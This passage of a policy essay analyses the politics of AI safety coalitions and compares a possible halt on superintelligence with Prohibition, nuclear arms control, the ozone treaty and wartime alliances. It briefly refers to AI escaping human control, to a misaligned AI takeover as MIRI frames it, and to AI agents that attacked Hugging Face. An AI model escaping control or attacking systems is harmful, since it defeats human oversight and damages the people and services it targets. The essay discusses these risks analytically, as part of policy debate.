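| Public First | Binding safety rules | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | 1 won, none lost | None won, 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Pro-industry | None | None won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and 10 of the 11 Republicans lost, regardless of what their backers thought about AI. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

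Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026, so many Republicans would have lost without any advertising about AI. Suppose a Republican won a seat by 6 points in 2024 and lost it by 3 in 2026, a swing of 9 points. If similar Republicans whom nobody targeted suffered an average swing of 8 points, the advertising might explain 1 point, and the candidate would probably have lost anyway. Campaign groups also choose targets who already look vulnerable, which further inflates the groups' success rates. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the AI Populists opposed, is the only target whose defeat the national swing toward Democrats can't explain.

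A primary avoids this problem because all the candidates belong to the same party. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost a closely watched Democratic primary for Congress in June. His loss is a bad sign for the safety faction, but the result of a single race also depends on the other candidates.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, and no candidate's party was on those ballots. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without thinking that AI might kill them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll with a similar uncertainty. More than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question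 didn't separate AI from data centres.

### When allies mean different things

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the idea of a conflationary alliance in 2023, after asking people what they meant by "consciousness". He heard more than a dozen answers, from being awake to feeling pleasure and pain. Everyone who says that consciousness matters appears to be on the same side, and each person's view benefits from the others' apparent support. This gives them a reason not to define the word, because a definition could show some of them that they disagree.

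Parents, teachers and alignment researchers could form a coalition around "AI safety" while meaning different things by it. A parent may mean a chatbot that doesn't encourage suicide, a teacher may mean privacy for students, and an alignment researcher may mean a system that can't escape human control. Legislators could then pass an "AI safety law" that satisfied the parent and the teacher but did nothing to keep AI under human control, and the public might think the problem was solved.

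Some safety researchers also worry that an alliance that spends its time on today's chatbots could delay politicians' understanding of what superintelligence might do. The measures these researchers consider adequate, such as an international halt, are so drastic that politicians would support them only with that understanding. A politician who imagines a slightly better chatbot may sign a declaration against superintelligence but won't risk a trade dispute to prevent it.

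Suleyman's signature shows that people can sign the same statement while interpreting its words differently. A few months before the Declaration, he had announced a team at Microsoft to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. Suleyman could argue that this respects the Declaration's conditions, but another signatory might think the Declaration would prohibit his team's work.

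Allies can state their differences without ending the alliance. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute did this when it published its own demands alongside the shared ones. Partners can also replace a broad word with a specific test. If the rule is that "an operator must be able to shut the system down within a minute", a parent, a bishop and an engineer can all check for the same thing, even if they want it for different reasons.

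### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, described another problem in 1983. Some states and counties banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their lawful competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. A politician could give the Baptists' reasons in public while helping the bootleggers.

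In a 2023 essay, Andreessen applied this to AI. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who want rules that keep out competitors. The charge is plausible because regulation often costs small companies proportionately more. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. Anthropic's $40 million donation could therefore be both a sincere contribution to safety and a good investment.

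But a rule can be good even if bootleggers profit from it. Closing shops on Sunday might have reduced drinking no matter who gained from it. Andreessen and the other opponents of regulation are also a mix of people with principles about freedom and progress and people with money at stake. He invests in AI companies and helped to fund Leading the Future.

Looking at what a rule requires is more useful than guessing at its supporters' motives. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it is a poor way to keep out start-ups. A law that required every developer to buy the same expensive licence would deserve more suspicion. The Declaration's signatories want to prevent AI companies from having "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, and unions and parents' groups could help by closely reading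 any bill that a company supports.

### The price of company ties

Safety researchers often work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on donors who do. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to these companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. Someone who distrusts large technology companies may dismiss a researcher's warning because of these ties, even if the researcher has never changed a conclusion to please an employer.

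These ties also divide the groups that want regulation. Anthropic partly funds Public First, while Guardrails Alliance, one of the AI Populist groups, says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". If Guardrails Alliance succeeds, candidates may refuse help from Public First too. Guardrails Alliance accepts donations from people who work in the AI industry, so it evidently distinguishes between employees and their companies, but voters who see only a headline about AI money may not make that distinction.

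Cutting every tie would remove much of what researchers can offer a coalition. A teachers' union can mobilise voters, but it can't say from experience how a frontier company decides whether to delay a model. Coxon's posts spread so widely partly because he had worked at two of the companies he was criticising. His resignation also made him more credible, because it is hard to see as a way to sell Anthropic's products. He still felt the need to deny that it was a "marketing stunt".

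Few researchers can resign to gain the public's trust, and a company would probably be less safe if all its worried employees left. Those who stay can disclose their shares and funding, and leave judgments about their own company's models to people without such interests. This won't satisfy Williams, whose objection is partly about values, but it would help a union leader decide which advice to check more carefully.

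### The Anti-Saloon League

Protestant churchgoers founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio in 1893 to close the saloons, and it became the main force behind national Prohibition. Its allies supported Prohibition for different reasons. Some women's groups blamed alcohol for violence and poverty at home. Employers wanted sober workers, reformers wanted to break the power of politicians who did business in saloons, and some supporters disliked the immigrants who drank there.

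The League made one demand at a time. At first it asked legislators to let each community vote on whether to ban saloons. Later it sought statewide bans, and from 1913 it campaigned for a constitutional amendment. It would support a candidate from either party, even one who drank, as long as he voted against alcohol. It took no position on tariffs, railways or anything else that might have divided its supporters.

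Politicians learned to fear the League. In 1904 the Republican governor of Ohio, Myron Herrick, forced legislators to weaken one of its bills, and the League campaigned against his re-election the following year. Herrick lost, while the other Republicans running for statewide office won. This is much better evidence of a campaign's influence than any result in the table of the 2026 midterms, because the party's popularity can't explain why only Herrick lost.

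The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. The League was helped by a new federal income tax, which made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and by the First World War, which turned people against German-American brewers. But the League was ready to use these advantages because its supporters had already agreed on what to ask for.

Its victory also exposed a disagreement. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many people had assumed beer and light wine would stay legal. Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which banned both. The League defended the strict limit even as illegal bars and gangs spread. Some early supporters changed sides, including Pauline Sabin, who founded a large women's organisation for repeal. Wealthy opponents hoped new taxes on alcohol would let the government cut income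 taxes. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933, after the Depression had made jobs and tax revenue scarce.

The League's method suits AI campaigners better than its law does. A coalition with 33 principles could choose one, such as outside testing that can block a release, and support any candidate who would vote for it. Public First comes closest to this by supporting both parties, though the national swing in 2026 makes it hard to tell whether this worked. Choosing one demand would be harder for the Pro-Human coalition than it was for the League, whose allies all wanted saloons closed, though for different reasons. Parents or unions in the Pro-Human coalition might have to campaign for years on someone else's priority.

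AI campaigners could also avoid the League's mistake by settling the definition before the vote and letting regulators change the limit as they learn more. A ban on "superintelligence" that didn't define the word could cover far more or far less research than its supporters expected.

Prohibition seems to have reduced drinking, even though it was later repealed. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70%. A ban that lasted 13 years, as Prohibition did, might be long enough for people who want to hold back superintelligence while researchers learn how to control it. But although Prohibition had some effect despite thousands of illegal bars, a ban on superintelligence would need much better compliance, because a single secret project could defeat it.

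## What nuclear arms control, the ozone treaty and wartime alliances show

Prohibition bound only one country, but a limit on superintelligence would have to bind rival governments. Five cases from the twentieth century show how hard that is and when it can work: the failed 1946 plan to put nuclear energy under international control, the 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, and two alliances between enemies in the Second World War. The account of each case covers what the partners disagreed about, what they demanded together, what made joint action possible, what it achieved, and how it ended.

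### The Baruch Plan

Before the atomic bomb was used, some of the scientists who built it wanted it put under international control. In June 1945 James Franck, Leo Szilard and five colleagues sent the US government a report about this. In its closing passage, reprinted in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, they warned that the only effective protection they knew of besides international control was to disperse America's major cities and essential industries.

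Scientists who wanted international control still disagreed about other decisions. Franck's group asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, but an official panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi rejected the idea, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists later split over the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes Edward Teller telling Fermi in 1945 that nobody could prevent this weapon, only delay it by some years, and that understanding it might give international control a firmer basis. Four years later, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

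The most detailed plan for international control came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which Oppenheimer wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

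People supported the plan for different reasons. The scientists feared an arms race. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his own department. Some officials who cared mainly about American power thought negotiating would please the public and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress found acceptable, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Baruch made two changes that the Soviet Union was bound to dislike. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were secrecy about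 its research and its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months. Only the United States had any, so it would take the first risk, which Baruch had wanted the Soviet Union to take.

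In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's archive that make it doubtful that better drafting would have saved the plan. In November Stalin had approved a call for permanent international inspection, soon after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

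Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have been fatal. One was that the Soviets would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat. Another was a bad forecast by General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. He usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, so officials who believed him had little reason to bargain away the American monopoly. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

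The scientists did win civilian control of atomic energy at home, which many of them had wanted and Congress approved in August 1946. But that campaign took time and energy away from international control. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes international control as the goal they wanted most and least knew how to pursue. News of Soviet spies had already turned many Americans against sharing anything. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked the government to withdraw from the talks, and by 1950 money troubles and anti-communist investigations had practically shut down the scientists' movement. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

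### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

A narrower demand, for a limited test ban, succeeded in 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). One American explosion in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and people around the world began to protest against the tests.

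Fallout was only one reason to stop nuclear testing. President Eisenhower complained that the case for more testing offered only an endless arms race. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that testing made the United States look militaristic and could cost it allies. President Kennedy worried most about proliferation, and in March 1963 imagined a future in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. He particularly wanted to stop China from getting them, while Soviet leaders were more afraid of West Germany getting them. Kennedy (1963) defended the treaty on several of these grounds that July in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*.

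All these people could support a ban on every kind of test, which was the original demand. The main opponents were the American military chiefs and weapons scientists such as Teller. They thought that the United States needed tests to stay ahead and that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing underground.

Verification was much easier for atmospheric tests than for underground ones. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive material that other countries can detect from a distance, while a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

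The governments then argued for years about how many visits to allow. The Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. They later came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in 1961, and hinted at two or three again at the end of 1962.

The difference mattered because a country that cheated might test more than once. The American figures imply about 100 unexplained tremors a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random, 20 visits would give them a 68% chance of catching at least one test, eight visits a 35% chance, and three visits a 14% chance. Good intelligence about where to look would have improved these odds.

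Part of the dispute rested on a mistake. In early 1959 the Americans announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that nobody corrected the error for several years. But accurate figures might not have satisfied the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who didn't want inspectors in the country at all. He later wrote that they would have discovered the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

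In August 1962, according to the IAEA (the UN's nuclear agency), the United States and Britain offered a choice between a ban on all tests, with inspections, and a ban on all except underground tests, without inspections. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, and the following June Kennedy made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the narrower ban within weeks and signed it on 5 August 1963. Kennedy told the Senate that it covered "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". The US military chiefs accepted it on conditions that included better monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

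The treaty gave some of its supporters much more of what they wanted than others. People worried about fallout got most of what they had asked for, because the three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China refused to sign and kept testing there for years. People worried about the arms race got little, because underground testing became routine. About 75% of all nuclear tests during the Cold War took place underground, according to the United Nations. The effect on proliferation was mixed. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

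Once most of the fallout had stopped, many campaigners probably had less reason to continue. The movement for a complete ban revived only as the Cold War ended. Governments signed one in 1996, but Republicans in the US Senate blocked US ratification. The imaginary experts A, B and C would also risk losing support for the remaining measures if they passed their favourites one at a time.

### The Montreal Protocol

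Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and thousands of other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. Others had already worked out that chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from the sun's most harmful ultraviolet rays.

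Governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs in Montreal in September 1987, before scientists had settled whether CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. Benedick (2005), who led the American team, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the negotiators could prove little. Computer models sometimes contradicted one another, and at existing emissions they did not predict a global loss of ozone for at least another twenty years. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear decline outside the polar regions. British scientists had reported a seasonal "ozone hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but it didn't fit the models, and most scientists thought it was an anomaly.

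Companies and governments were divided too. The European Community, then twelve countries, led the opposition and relied heavily on data from a few chemical companies. Benedick's team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. An Indian diplomat dismissed the subject as a "rich man's problem". Some officials in President Reagan's own administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade Reagan to support strong controls.

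To sign the ozone treaty, governments only had to agree that the risk from CFCs justified a limited cut, not that CFCs had already done harm. The treaty covered just eight chemicals. It called for halving CFC production by 1998, according to ACHR News' *The 1990s the decade of refrigerant chaos*.

DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world CFC market, had long opposed controls. It said that the theory predicted only slow damage, so there seemed to be time to do more research first. Smith (1998) reports that the company then changed sides and lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a binding treaty with deeper cuts. That account is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times (1988), which reports that in early March 1988, months after the treaty, DuPont's chairman still said that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions and that the company would not stop making CFCs.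 The company reversed its position about three weeks later.

DuPont probably moved in two steps, first accepting a limit on everyone and later agreeing to give up the product. New evidence explains the timing of the second step. That month an international team reported that ozone over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969. DuPont could no longer justify waiting mainly on the grounds that the damage was slow or theoretical.

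Commercial interests probably made both steps easier. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. American law already allowed the government to restrict CFCs without conclusive proof of harm, so DuPont expected restrictions at home, and a treaty might impose them on its European rivals too. Falkner (2005) argues that companies helped to shape the ozone rules because they controlled the technology. DuPont could be what Yandle calls a bootlegger, a group that supports a regulation because it profits from it, and still be right about the ozone layer.

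Halving production would not have been enough, because CFCs last for decades and chlorine would have gone on building up in the stratosphere. Scientists soon concluded that the Antarctic hole would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its existing level, about three parts per billion, and that the level had to fall to two. The negotiators had expected to learn more, so the treaty provided for panels of independent experts to review the science, the technology and the costs regularly. Governments used the findings to replace the cut with a complete phase-out and to extend the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

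The first limit also made the later ones cheaper to meet. Once companies knew the CFC market would shrink, they had a reason to look for alternatives, and AT&T began to clean circuit boards with a substance from citrus fruit. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Benedick gives much of the credit to science and diplomacy. The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, suggests that substitutes mattered at least as much. Rich countries agreed to stop most uses of it by 2005 under the same treaty, with the same expert panels. But many farmers had no equally good replacement, and American strawberry growers won exemptions for about another decade.

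### The Allies and the Second United Front

MIRI's researchers think treaties like these are an incomplete guide to the international halt they want. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons mainly stops more countries from getting them, while a halt would apply to everyone, including the superpowers. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a military alliance against an urgent threat. MIRI considers it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other will have enough doubt to hesitate. Some companies and governments would still try to build it, so the partners would have to prevent them. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of its GDP a year.

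The Allies are the best-known example. Britain and the United States distrusted the communist Soviet Union, which distrusted them too. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, offered help at once. The three governments later demanded Germany's unconditional surrender and got it in May 1945. By then they were quarrelling over Poland, and within two years they were in the Cold War.

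The Second United Front, between China's Nationalists and Communists, was weaker. The two parties had been fighting a civil war for about a decade when Japan threatened to conquer China. In December 1936 two Nationalist generals kidnapped their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to make him fight Japan instead of the Communists. Communist troops nominally joined the national army after Japan launched a full-scale invasion the following summer. But in January 1941 Nationalist forces attacked one of the Communist armies and killed or captured thousands of its soldiers. Both parties kept resisting Japan while preparing to fight each other again. Large-scale civil war resumed in 1946, and the Communists won in 1949.

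MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. It points out that partners can plan for what follows, as the Allies did in 1944 when they met at Bretton Woods to design a new financial system. The Soviet Union attended the conference but then declined to join the system.

The renewed conflict doesn't prove that either alliance was a mistake, since Germany and Japan lost. But the main alliance against Germany won in less than four years, while a halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades, until researchers knew how to build such AI safely.

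The Allies also failed to be open with one another about their research, which is the kind of cooperation a halt would need most. They could fight Germany together without inspecting one another's laboratories, and the Americans and British hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union throughout the war. When the physicist Niels Bohr suggested in 1944 that they tell Stalin about it, Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Soviet spies were already stealing the project's secrets. Two countries could likewise agree that superintelligence was a common threat and still suspect each other of building it.

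### What separates the successes from the failures

MIRI lists seven alliances between rivals, from the Greek cities that resisted Persia to the campaign against Islamic State. All seven formed, but successes are easier to remember than failures. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to form an alliance against Germany and failed, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. Most of the 1941 allies had taken part in those talks and faced the same enemy, but Stalin joined them only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a coalition that formed only after an AI attacked would be too late.

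Fear alone can't ensure success, because many people in 1946 expected the next war to destroy whole cities, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Partners also didn't need to agree on reasons to succeed, since their motives differed in every case. The table gives a rough judgment of four other conditions.

| Condition | Baruch Plan | Test ban | Ozone treaty | Wartime alliances | Limit on frontier AI |
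|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone could see the danger | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Partners could check on one another | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Not yet |
| There was a substitute for what they gave up | No | Yes | Soon | Not needed | Few |
| The first steps left nobody badly exposed | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends on the design |
| Result | Failed | Lasted, but stayed narrow | Lasted and grew | Won, then split | Undecided |

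The availability of substitutes may be the most neglected of these conditions. The test ban let weapons scientists keep testing underground, and the ozone treaty let chemical companies sell new refrigerants. People who could have blocked each treaty could accept it because they kept most of what they valued. The Baruch Plan would have required governments to do without the atomic bomb, which had no substitute.

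Both treaties also dealt with substances that escape into the atmosphere. A country can detect a neighbour's atmospheric nuclear test without entering its territory, and monitoring stations can detect violations of the ozone treaty in a similar way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

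Five cases can't establish any of this firmly, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can find conditions that fit them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the early nuclear years are a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore put more weight on how the people involved formed their beliefs and plans than on the plan's failure.

### Which conditions AI lacks

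People who worry about AI don't agree on who the enemy is, whereas the Soviet leadership had no doubt after Germany invaded in 1941. MIRI admits that someone could object that the threat from AI isn't clear, external or even defeatable, and suggests picturing a data centre full of geniuses as a hostile foreign state. That may work for people who fear a takeover by misaligned AI. But for those who fear a coup, the enemy is a person, perhaps a member of the government that would enforce the halt.

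The danger from AI is also harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, and people can reasonably disagree about what the attack means for more capable systems. The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because governments signed it before the evidence was conclusive. But they committed only to a limited cut in chemicals that companies could replace, and they scheduled reviews in case they were wrong.

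A limit on AI would require a larger sacrifice. People could keep today's models, and specialised systems could do some of the work of a more general one, though these would be poor substitutes if a company hopes to sell AI that can do any office job or a government hopes for a lasting military lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can destroy its enemy even after a surprise attack. But there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, which makes it harder for rivals to accept being equal.

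Some differences between AI and these earlier cases favour efforts to control AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their economic systems are less opposed. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments might control the supply at its source, as they did with CFCs.

Governments could also copy the ozone treaty by starting with a modest limit and reviewing it regularly, but the reviews would have to come much faster. The first major revision of the ozone treaty took almost three years, while AI went from writing generally correct code by default to finding and exploiting security holes in about five months.

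Checking what happens inside a data centre is harder than sampling the air. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the missile talks of the 1970s as a reason for hope, because the superpowers could monitor each other with less need for inspections on the ground. The satellites that could count missile silos can also find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

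Better technology could solve part of that problem, as it did for nuclear tests. By 2003, monitors were very likely to detect any test above one kiloton, even underground. But politicians who opposed a complete ban didn't change their minds. George W. Bush campaigned against the 1996 treaty partly on the grounds that nobody could verify it.
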